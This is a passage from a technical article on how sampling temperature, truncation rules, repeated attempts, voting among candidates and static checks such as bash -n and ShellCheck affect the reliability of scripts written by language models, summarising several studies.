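| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

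At temperature 1 the choice of sampling rule hardly matters, because unlikely tokens have so little probability that the software rarely draws one. At temperature 2 the agent with top-p resolved no issues, while the agent with top-nσ resolved 51. Most of this difference comes from how many tokens each rule keeps. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, and once a high temperature has flattened the distribution, that includes most of the vocabulary.

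At temperature 2, min-p kept fewer tokens than P-less, yet the agent using min-p resolved 16 issues and the one using P-less resolved 50, so the token counts do not fully explain the results. Counts from stories are only a rough guide to code, where often just one next token is acceptable.

Most of these agents failed before the quality of their reasoning could matter. At temperature 1.5, across three Qwen3.5 models, the agents issued an average of 15 malformed commands per issue with top-k, 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. At temperature 2, the agents with top-k, top-p, Top-H or no rule stopped after three to nine steps. A parser would at least catch these failures.

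Allowing one extra candidate token at each step can be enough to cause such errors. Roush and colleagues changed top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens, which had helped stop models from repeating themselves in fiction. For coding agents, the change raised the number of malformed commands per issue from 0.04 to 1.4 at temperature 1.5, and from 0.06 to 9.6 at temperature 2. The share of issues resolved fell to 42% at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2.

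The difference between top-p and top-nσ appears with more than one model and more than one set of issues. On 100 fresh issues at temperature 2, three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes resolved 46, 62 and 53 with top-nσ and none with top-p. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced min-p, but the rule that did best here comes from another group.

Google's Gemma-4-31B was an exception, resolving between 49% and 55% of the fresh issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule. In stories at that temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token for Gemma, compared with tens of thousands for several other models. Roush and colleagues suspect the cause is a feature of Gemma that caps its scores, but they did not test this separately.

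In the first table, the model resolved 36 issues with top-nσ at temperature 1 and 51 at temperature 2, but this does not necessarily mean that a higher temperature improves code. More of the agents at temperature 1 failed to submit a patch, in some cases because they ran out of steps. On the fresh issues, the same model resolved 46 at both temperatures.

To test whether the order of truncation and temperature matters, Roush and colleagues applied each truncation rule at temperature 1, then applied the higher temperature only to the tokens that remained. In this order, top-p at 0.95 scored 25% at temperature 1.5 on structured tasks such as converting a web page into a table, compared with 1% in the usual order. Stories generated with min-p, Top-H and P-less kept their quality up to temperature 3. Those generated with top-p recovered only partly, and those with top-k barely at all, because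 both rules keep some unlikely tokens even at temperature 1.

### One program at a time

An agent runs many commands, and one malformed command can end its work, so agent results exaggerate the effect of temperature on a single script. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, is a closer match to writing a single script. Roush and colleagues gave two models 175 problems, with two answers per problem and up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning and program together. The table shows the percentage of correct programs.

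| Rule | Qwen3.8-27B, *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.3 | Qwen3.6-27B, *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, 0.95 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| P-less | 62.0 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 49.7 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

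For Qwen3.8-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the failure rate by about one percentage point at most. Raising it from 1 to 1.3 increased the failure rate under top-p from 39% to 49% but did not change it under the other sampling rules.

The pattern is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which ran out of tokens on about half of its answers regardless of the settings. At temperature 0.6, it did significantly worse with Top-H and P-less than with top-p. The first two rules often leave only one token to choose from, so their results resemble greedy decoding. Too little randomness can apparently also hurt the performance of a model that reasons at length.

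### Earlier studies

In an earlier study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) asked nine models multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, ten times each at temperatures from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. They also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its accuracy fell above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text no longer made sense.

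This experiment could easily have missed an effect on code, because a stray character may break a shell command, while a model can write a clumsy sentence and still get a multiple-choice question right. Each model except GPT-3.5 also answered only 100 different questions.

*Optimizing Large Language Model Hyperparameters for Code Generation* (Arora, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) tested functions that GPT-3.5 wrote for 13 Python tasks under 1,134 combinations of settings. About 90% of the 14,742 attempts were correct. The number of correct functions stayed fairly constant up to temperature 1, then fell, and was much lower beyond 1.5.

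They nevertheless recommend a temperature below 0.5, a more precise threshold than their data can support. They tried each combination of settings once per task, and the tasks were very easy, such as doubling a number. Many combinations also included extreme penalties for repeating words, which are a poor idea for code because it has to repeat its variable names. The results were best with the frequency penalty at zero.

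*Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on harder material. GPT-4o wrote 548 Java methods (functions that belong to a larger program) taken from public projects, each ten times at temperatures of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2. Between 36.4% and 37.7% of the answers compiled and passed the existing tests, with no significant difference between temperatures.

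The result at temperature 2 is surprising, since the performance of GPT-3.5 and most of the open models dropped sharply at much lower temperatures. Donato and colleagues set top-p to 0.95, while Arora and colleagues left it at its default of 1, which removes no tokens. If OpenAI's software applied top-p before temperature, top-p would have removed most of the unlikely tokens. GPT-4o's scores may also resemble Gemma's. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the study did not record which tokens were available at each step.

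Top-p seemed to matter much more than temperature. When Donato and colleagues lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0 at a temperature of 1.2, the success rate rose from 37.6% to 49.3%. But a top-p of 0 should be equivalent to a temperature of 0, since both should leave only the most likely token (greedy decoding), and the success rate at temperature 0 was only 36.4%, 13 points lower. OpenAI's software may handle a top-p of 0 differently, or something else may have changed between the runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence for choosing a very low top-p.

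One small experiment suggests that temperature matters even below 1. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025), GPT-4 tried to repair 20 faulty Python programs three times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and it failed especially often at the high end. The experiment included only 60 repair attempts per temperature, so it cannot outweigh the larger studies.

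The evidence suggests that the failure rate is fairly flat between temperatures of 0 and 1 and rises somewhere above 1. Where the rise begins depends on the model and the truncation rule. Small effects below that point are still possible. If a model fails on 2% of scripts, halving its failure rate raises its success rate by only one percentage point, which none of these experiments could have detected. Averages can also hide large changes on individual tasks.

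### What temperature 0 does and does not guarantee

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but can still produce errors. Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to the faulty `-mtime 30` and 45% to the correct `-mtime +30`. Nearly half of its scripts would be correct at temperature 1, but all of them would be wrong at temperature 0. If the percentages were reversed, all of them would be correct at temperature 0. Over many tasks, these gains and losses can roughly cancel out, which may be why average failure rates change so little with temperature.

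Renze and Guven saw something like this in two of their ten subject areas. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a given question right every time or never. At higher temperatures its answers to each question were mixed, but its average accuracy was similar. Donato and colleagues give the example of a short Java method that checks whether the rows of a matrix differ in length. GPT-4o's ten attempts at temperature 0 were all invalid, with missing brackets and misnamed variables, but it produced versions that passed the tests at temperatures of 1.2 and 2.

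Greedy decoding can miss the most probable script. Suppose a script can begin with either of two commands. The first has a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations, so each complete script that begins with it has a probability of 20%. The second has a probability of 40% and only one continuation, so the complete script also has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks the first command because it is more probable, and therefore produces a script half as probable as the alternative.

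For models that write long reasoning before they answer, temperature 0 can raise the failure rate. Roush and colleagues tested small open models on competition mathematics and found that under greedy decoding (temperature 0), between 50% and 61% of the reasoning texts ended up repeating the same passage until they ran out of tokens. Greedy decoding solved 30.6% of one set of problems, while top-nσ sampling at temperature 1 solved about 40%. The effect may be smaller for a current model writing a script, because these were mathematics problems and fairly weak models.

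Even at temperature 0, a model may not give the same output each time. Er and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4's repairs of the same program were, on a scale where 1 means identical text. At temperature 0, the average similarity was 0.91 for a program that reverses a linked list and 0.40 for one that searches a graph.

A likely cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the mix can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the two scripts can differ completely from that token on.

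An administrator who has tested a script should save it and run the saved copy, because asking the model for the script again may produce a different one, even at temperature 0.

### Models that do not accept a temperature

Much of this is unavailable to users of the strongest hosted models, according to the providers' instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which two of the models do not allow. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* covers the previous version on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service.

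| Model | Temperature | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | not accepted | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not accepted | low to max, default medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | only with effort "none" | none, then low to max, default medium |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with effort "none" | "none" allowed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | omit | five levels, default high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | 1.0 or unset | low to max, default high |

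Older reasoning models had this restriction too. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noted in a table of older models that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters.

Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, temperature, top-p and top-k are ignored in this way in requests for Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A developer could set the temperature to 0 there and wrongly believe that this had made the scripts more consistent.

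Reasoning effort is the main setting that remains. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check whether a path may be empty or a file name may contain a space. Changing reasoning effort can affect the failure rate far more than changing the temperature between 0 and 1, as it did for Opus 4.8 on QuoteBench.

More effort takes more time and tokens, however, and it does not make the output repeatable. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI recommends starting at medium and going higher only if the improvement is worth it. GPT-6 also lets a developer change the effort mid-conversation, so an agent's software could use low effort while the agent lists files and raise it before the agent writes a command that deletes them.

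### Choosing a setting for one attempt

For a hosted model with reasoning, the practical setting to adjust is the effort level, and the sampling settings should be left out of the request. For an open model, or a hosted one with reasoning turned off, the developer's recommended temperature is a sensible starting point if it is no higher than 1. A model that does not reason can write short scripts at a temperature near 0, which makes problems easier to reproduce. A reasoning model should not run at 0 without a test for repetitive loops in its output.

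There is little reason to raise the temperature above 1 for a single attempt. Someone who does should use top-nσ with *n* at 1 or below, which llama.cpp offers, or a strict min-p. They should also check whether the software applies temperature first. Repetition penalties should stay at zero unless a test shows they help.

The first thing to test is whether the temperature setting has any effect. One can ask the model for a random word 30 times at the lowest temperature the service accepts, then 30 times at a higher temperature within the normal range. If the answers vary just as much at both temperatures, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

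The comparison should use the same tasks at both settings, with everything else held fixed and a fresh environment for each run. Only the tasks on which the two settings disagree help show which is better. If the settings were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. With 12 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then occur by chance in about 4% of experiments, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 in about 15%. Roush and colleagues used this method, known as a sign test, and found a split of 51 to 0 in favour of top-nσ over top-p, which would almost never occur by chance.

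Differences at ordinary temperatures will be much smaller. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 6% from one of 4% takes roughly 1,900 independent scripts per setting, or fewer if both settings run on the same tasks and mostly fail on the same ones. Results from small tests can vary widely between runs. When Roush and colleagues repeated a 50-issue experiment with the same model at temperature 1, the result fell from 46% to 38% for top-p and from 48% to 30% for P-less. Someone who had changed a setting between those runs would probably have attributed the drop to that change.

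## Generating several scripts and choosing one

A model that writes a faulty script may write a correct one on its next attempt, so a user can ask for several scripts and run only one. The benefit depends on how often at least one of the scripts is correct and whether there is a way to identify a correct one.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

If each script has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, then pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* scripts is correct, equals $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows *p*, and putting the observed share of correct scripts in its place gives a result that is too low on average. The usual estimator avoids this bias. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, trace it to the 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One generates *n* scripts for a task, where *n* is at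 least *k*, counts the *c* correct ones and calculates

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* scripts that contain no correct script. Suppose 3 of 10 scripts are correct and *k* is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five scripts from the ten, 21 contain only incorrect scripts, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The estimate for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

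In calculating pass@k, *n* has to be the number of separate scripts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues warn against using the number of tests run on a single script. A script that passes 4 of its 10 tests would then get a pass@5 of 0.98, although it is wrong and the model made no other attempt. In a small pilot with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent's changes passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests across five tasks but fully solved only one task.

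Pass@k is the wrong measure when a script must work every time. If a model writes a new clean-up script each night and 90% of its scripts are correct, the chance that five in a row are correct is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while the chance that at least one of the five is correct (pass@5) is 0.99999. Saving a tested script solves this problem if the request stays the same, but an agent that writes a new command at every step can't do that. Even if 99% of its commands are correct, the chance that 20 in a row are correct is only 82%.

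Two models with the same failure rate can differ both in pass@5, the chance that at least one of five scripts works, and in the chance that all five work. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass@5 is almost 100% and its chance of five successes is 59%. If another model always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, both figures are 90%, and extra attempts don't help.

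### The best temperature for many attempts

The temperature results so far are averages over many tasks. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect of temperature on individual questions. Four open models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) answered programming problems from LiveCodeBench, mathematics problems, and questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For most questions, the researchers drew about 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

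They found two shapes of curve when they plotted success rate against temperature. At temperature 0 a model gives the same answer each time, apart from rounding effects, so its success rate on a question is either 100% or zero. If that answer is correct, the success rate falls from 100% as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the success rate rises from zero to a peak, then falls as the output turns into noise. The model in the earlier example, which slightly prefers the faulty `-mtime 30`, has the second kind of curve.

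Orly and colleagues fitted their curves with a method that allows only one peak, so the smooth curves are not themselves evidence for a single peak. However, they report that very few questions departed from the single-peak pattern and that most of those departures could be statistical noise.

The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. This table shows the share of programming problems that Mistral 7B Instruct solved at least once:

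| Temperature | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 38.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | 47.5% | 81.4% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 46.6% | 82.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 58.5% |

These percentages overstate the model's success rate because they cover only 359 of the 975 problems. Orly and colleagues left out every problem that the model never or almost never solved. Over all 975, its best success rate for a single attempt would be about 7%.

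The best temperature can rise with the number of attempts. Suppose a model is given two tasks. At a low temperature, it always solves the first and never solves the second. At a higher temperature, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, the low temperature is better, with an average success rate of 50% against 45%. With 16 attempts per task, the model still solves only the first task at the low temperature, but at the higher one it almost certainly solves the first and has an 81% chance of solving the second.

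This effect varies by model. For Qwen3-8B, the best temperature on the programming problems rose from 0.1 with one attempt to 1.2 with 16 attempts. For GPT-OSS 20B it fell from 0.9 to 0.8, and for Qwen3-0.6B it stayed at 0.7.

Difficulty explains part of the pattern. Orly and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success at the best temperature. A question that a model solves 10% of the time has a difficulty of about 9.5. On the programming problems, the best temperature tended to be somewhat higher for harder questions, once the researchers set aside the many questions whose best temperature was close to 0. Harder questions also had a narrower range of temperatures that worked well. With 16 attempts, a model solves very easy questions at almost any reasonable temperature and fails on very hard ones at all of them. The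 questions with a difficulty near 16 therefore largely determine which temperature is best.

Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to spread each number of attempts over several temperatures, which could help because questions differ in their best temperature. The best spread did barely better than a single temperature chosen for that number of attempts, though it did about 10% better than any single temperature used for every number of attempts. For Mistral with 16 attempts, the best spread and the best single temperature both solved 47.5% of the problems, while an even spread over all 16 temperatures solved 41.9%.

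Mixing temperatures gains so little because each attempt at one temperature leaves one fewer for the others. If two tasks each have a 10% success rate at their own best temperature and close to zero at the other's, eight attempts at each temperature give each task a 57% chance of at least one success. If a temperature in between has a 6% success rate on both tasks, 16 attempts there give each a 63% chance. Splitting the attempts is better only if the success rate at the in-between temperature is about half the peak rate or lower. At 4%, for example, 16 attempts give each task a 48% chance.

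An even spread of temperatures is still a reasonable choice for someone who cannot test them first. All of this applies mainly to open models, since several of the strongest hosted models do not let users set the temperature.

### Drawing until a check accepts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k candidate scripts is correct. In real use, a correct script also has to be identified, and the available check will make mistakes.

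Suppose that 60% of a model's scripts are correct, that the check has a false rejection rate of 10%, and that the software keeps drawing scripts until the check accepts one. By the earlier formula, 3.6% of accepted scripts are wrong if the false acceptance rate is 5%, and 15.6% if it is 25%. Both shares are far below the 40% without a check, but drawing more scripts does not lower them further.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this situation. Let *s* be the share of all scripts that the check accepts, and let *f* and *r* be the failure rate and the false rejection rate as before. If the software draws at most *N* scripts, the chance that it ends up with a correct one is

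$$\frac{(1-f)(1-r)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the share of accepted scripts that are correct, and the second is the chance that the check accepts at least one script. More attempts raise only the second factor. In the example with 5% false acceptance, the chance of ending with a correct script is 54% after one attempt and 88% after three, and it cannot exceed 96.4% however many attempts are made. With 25% false acceptance, the chance is 54% after one attempt, 80% after three and at most 84.4%.

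The same formula holds if the software draws all *N* scripts first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random, so it may as well stop at the first accepted script. In a simulation based on programming-contest results, Iyengar found that stopping there used 5% to 25% less of the budget with almost the same success.

When a model gets only one attempt, a check can lower the number of successes. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt. When a model reviewed the patches and let through only those above a fixed score, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. These rates don't measure the benefit of stopping wrong patches, which may well outweigh the loss when a script deletes files.

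### Why hard tasks spoil the calculation

The formula assumes that each new script has the same chance of being correct, but a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured success rates was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

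Repeated failure also makes it more likely that an accepted script is wrong. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the other 40%. Suppose the check still has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, and judges each new script independently. After one attempt per task, 3.6% of the accepted scripts are wrong, as before. This rises to 8.7% with up to three attempts and 21% with up to ten. The easy tasks soon have a correct script accepted, while the model keeps producing incorrect scripts for each hard task until the check wrongly accepts one or the attempts run out.

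Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in practice. They generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and accepted the first one that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others.

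They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When one wrong program did as much harm as four correct ones did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the harm was greater, it was sometimes best to make no attempt at all. The models are old and the original tests are not thorough, so the exact limit will not carry over to current systems, but the advice to set a low limit still applies, particularly for scripts that can destroy data. Several rejections in a row suggest that the task is too hard for the model or that the check is faulty, and generating another script is a poor response to either problem.

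A stronger model reduces the problem, although its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that accepted programs from stronger models were more often correct. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs to begin with. If a weak model is wrong 80% of the time and the tests pass 5% of its errors, about 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the tests pass 30% of its errors, the share is only about 3%. (These last figures are invented, and they assume that the tests never reject a correct program.)

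Different models often fail on the same tasks, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the mathematics problems gave a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

### Choosing by agreement

The software can compare the candidates with one another even when it has no correct answer to check them against. It runs them all on the same inputs, each in isolation, and looks for the result that most of them share. This helps because correct scripts have to give the same result, while faulty ones can fail in many different ways.

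For the log script, the inputs could be the same test directories an oracle would use, and the result would be the list of files that remain. If the inputs are too simple, faulty and correct versions end up in the same group.

Several methods for choosing among generated programs appeared in 2022. CodeT had a model write both programs and tests, then favoured those that agreed with each other. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, grouped up to a million programs by their outputs. MBR-Exec chose the program whose outputs most often matched those of the other candidates. It needs only inputs, so no model has to predict the correct output.

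Launer, Hübotter and colleagues tested a similar rule in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026). They dropped every program that crashed on any input. Each remaining program earned a point whenever its output matched another program's on the same input, and they chose the program with the most points. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30.8% of the problems with an average single attempt and 41.2% when this rule chose among 64 programs. At least one of the 64 was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so the rule achieved a little over half of the possible gain. The rule used the benchmark's own test inputs, which an ordinary user would not have.

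He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, generated the inputs automatically. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes 18 candidate programs.
2. A fuzzer, a program that keeps changing inputs to reach new parts of the code, runs one of the candidates for a minute and saves the useful inputs.
3. All the candidates run on those inputs, and the software measures how often each pair gives different results.
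4. The software divides the candidates into two groups by similarity and picks the most central program in the larger group.

This raised the success rate on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 13.5 points over a single attempt, depending on the model and how the candidates were produced. GPT-4o mini went from 40.9% to 54.4%, while GPT-5 nano, which had less room to improve, went from 88.5% to 91.2%. Most of the gain came from the first few candidates. GPT-4.1 nano solved 47.4% of the problems with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. Rewording the prompt in 18 ways to get more varied programs worked slightly less well than sending the same prompt 18 times.

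The inputs appear to matter more than the voting rule. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared three rules with Google's Gemini 3 and 3.1 models on two sets of short Python tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, one rule chose a correct program for 86.6% of the tasks when it used only the examples in the task description. The figure was 89.4% with random inputs and 97.2% when a model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list, and then filled in the values. Five inputs produced this last way were nearly as good as 50. The three rules never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points on the same inputs.

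Dropping every program that failed on any input, as Launer and colleagues did, worked much worse than the other rules and cut success to between 39% and 77%. A model-written input may be one the task doesn't allow, and a correct program may then properly stop with an error, so the rule is safe only when the inputs are valid.

For strong models on easy tasks, choosing a script by agreement among candidates brought almost no benefit. Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning level and benchmark, the clustering rule that Jiang and colleagues studied scored between 1.9 points below and 1.8 points above taking the first candidate that parsed. Typically, 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates behaved identically, so the rule had few different alternatives to choose from.

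These studies all used programs that turn an input into an output. A shell script also depends on the files around it and changes them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their fuzzer handles file handles, network connections and databases poorly, and that a program that depends on the time or on chance may give different outputs for the same input. For shell scripts, somebody has to prepare the test directories and compare the files left after each run.

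### When the candidates share an error

Choosing the version that most scripts agree on selects whatever the model writes most often, even if that is wrong. Suppose a model writes the faulty `-mtime 30` in 55% of its scripts and the correct version in the rest. If the software draws 15 scripts and follows the majority, it is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a single script. Drawing more scripts raises the error rate further.

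A majority vote can also miss the correct answer when it is rare. *Large Language Monkeys (2024)* drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems where correct answers appeared, but too rarely to win the vote. In the LAMMPS experiment, only one script in 80 simulated the niobium projectile correctly, so agreement among the scripts could hardly have identified it.

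Launer and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model by rewarding programs that matched the majority. The average success rate rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to between 44% and 47%. They attribute the fall to substantial agreement on wrong programs, which the training then rewarded.

Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which a correct candidate existed but their method chose a wrong one. The errors involved only 52 problems, 34 of which came up in more than one combination of settings. In 88 of the 119 cases, a single program written at temperature 0 was correct. Adding that program to the comparison takes little compute, but its answer should not automatically overrule the others, since the 119 cases include only those in which the method failed.

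Low agreement among the candidates may be a useful warning. In the problems where selection failed, the largest group contained an average of about 26 of the 50 candidates, well below the usual 38 to 48. An agent could therefore stop and ask for help when its candidates disagree, though a large majority does not prove that the candidates in it are right.

Disagreement between scripts can also be a sign that the request is ambiguous, as with the one for logs "older than 30 days". If seven of ten scripts delete a log that is 30 days and 20 hours old and three keep it, the majority vote doesn't show which reading the user meant.

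## Checks by parser, linter and formal verifier

Comparing scripts does not help when most of them contain the same error. A static check, in which a fixed program reads the script without running it, can still find the error if the program is designed to detect it. The check needs no language model, gives the same result every time and often takes only milliseconds.

The table covers three static checks of the faulty log-deletion scripts and a dry run, in which a tool lists the changes it would make without making them.

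| Fault | Parser | ShellCheck | Do the names exist? | Dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quotation mark | rejects | rejects | – | – |
| `-mtime 30` instead of `+30` | accepts | no warning | accepts | lists the wrong files |
| `xargs` splits file names | accepts | warns | accepts | shows the fault if each name has its own line |
| `LOG_DIR` may be empty | accepts | no warning | accepts | searches the whole machine, if the variable is empty at that moment |

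### Parsing and linting

The command `bash -n script.sh` reads the whole script with Bash's parser and runs none of it. This prevents a script with a syntax error near the end from running halfway. But `bash -n` treats a quoted string as plain text, so it misses errors in a quoted command that the script sends to a remote shell. It can also reject a valid script. If a script turns on Bash's extended wildcards with `shopt -s extglob`, `bash -n` does not run that line, so it reports a syntax error where the wildcards appear. Running `bash -O extglob -n` avoids this.

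A linter looks for code that parses but often goes wrong. A classic example is an unquoted variable, because the shell may split its value at spaces or expand a wildcard in it. ShellCheck warns about these variables unless it can determine that the value is harmless. It also warns, as SC2038, about `find` piped into `xargs` without null characters between the filenames, so it catches that version of the log script.

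ShellCheck does not catch the version with the possibly empty variable, although this fault wiped the files of Steam users. The warning it added for the Steam pattern covers `rm`, but the log script deletes with `find`. ShellCheck also warns about variables that a script uses but never sets, but only if their names contain lowercase letters, since names in capitals usually come from outside the script, so it would flag `log_dir` but not `LOG_DIR`.

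`-mtime 30` is a valid way to select files that are 30 days old, so no linter could flag it. The error is that the script doesn't do what was requested, and ShellCheck can't detect this because it analyzes only the script.

ShellCheck also misses many faults in longer scripts. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues collected 116 documented bugs from 61 real shell programs. With its optional checks turned on, ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of them, 18 of which came from a single backup script whose developers had marked comments with `//` instead of `#`. In seven cases it gave the same warning after the bug was removed. The researchers then rewrote the code while keeping the 42 bugs, and ShellCheck found none of them. In the Steam script, moving a slash from the `rm` line to the line that sets the variable was enough to hide the bug.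 They designed the rewrites to expose this weakness, so zero is not a typical detection rate, but a model could easily write such a variant by chance.

In tests by Li and colleagues, ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the QuoteBench commands that failed when wrapped in an extra layer of quotation marks, because each command was well formed on its own. Rejecting every script that a checker flags would be too strict, since about a fifth of the multi-line scripts from the model that Yu and colleagues trained passed the functional tests but failed another check.

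### Type checks

Bash has almost no types to check, but a Python type checker such as Mypy or Pyright reports calls to functions that do not exist and arguments of the wrong type. It does this by reading the program together with descriptions of the libraries it uses.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested both tools on programs from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. Pyright flagged between 16% and 82% of the faulty programs, depending on the model and the tasks. Between 50% and 66% of Pyright's flags on GPT-4's programs were false alarms.

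The researchers examined 600 cases in which a program had misused a library, and judged that even improved static tools could catch at most 77% of them on one set of tasks and 48.5% on another. In one example, a program passed a list of pairs to a function that accepts only a one-dimensional list. Neither tool could detect the error because the library's type description did not include the number of dimensions.

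Fixing what a type checker reports does not necessarily make a program correct. When another model repaired GPT-4's failing data-science programs using Pyright's reports, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. A type checker would also have accepted the script that approved scaffold planks without a safety factor.

### Commands and options that do not exist

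A model may invent a command or an option. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) ran `bash -n`, looked up the command on the local machine, and looked up its options in the help text and manual. The test set contained 1,986 valid commands from a collection of human-written examples. Althoubi also altered valid commands to make four equal groups of invalid ones: broken syntax, a missing command, an invented long option (two dashes and a word), and an invented short option (one dash and a single letter).

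| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and command name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Also long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All options except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The 50% in the first row follows from the design of the test, since broken syntax and missing commands made up half of the invalid set. Althoubi had used `bash -n` and a command lookup to confirm that those commands were invalid, so the same checks were bound to find them all. These checks would catch a much smaller share of the invalid commands from a model that rarely makes such mistakes.

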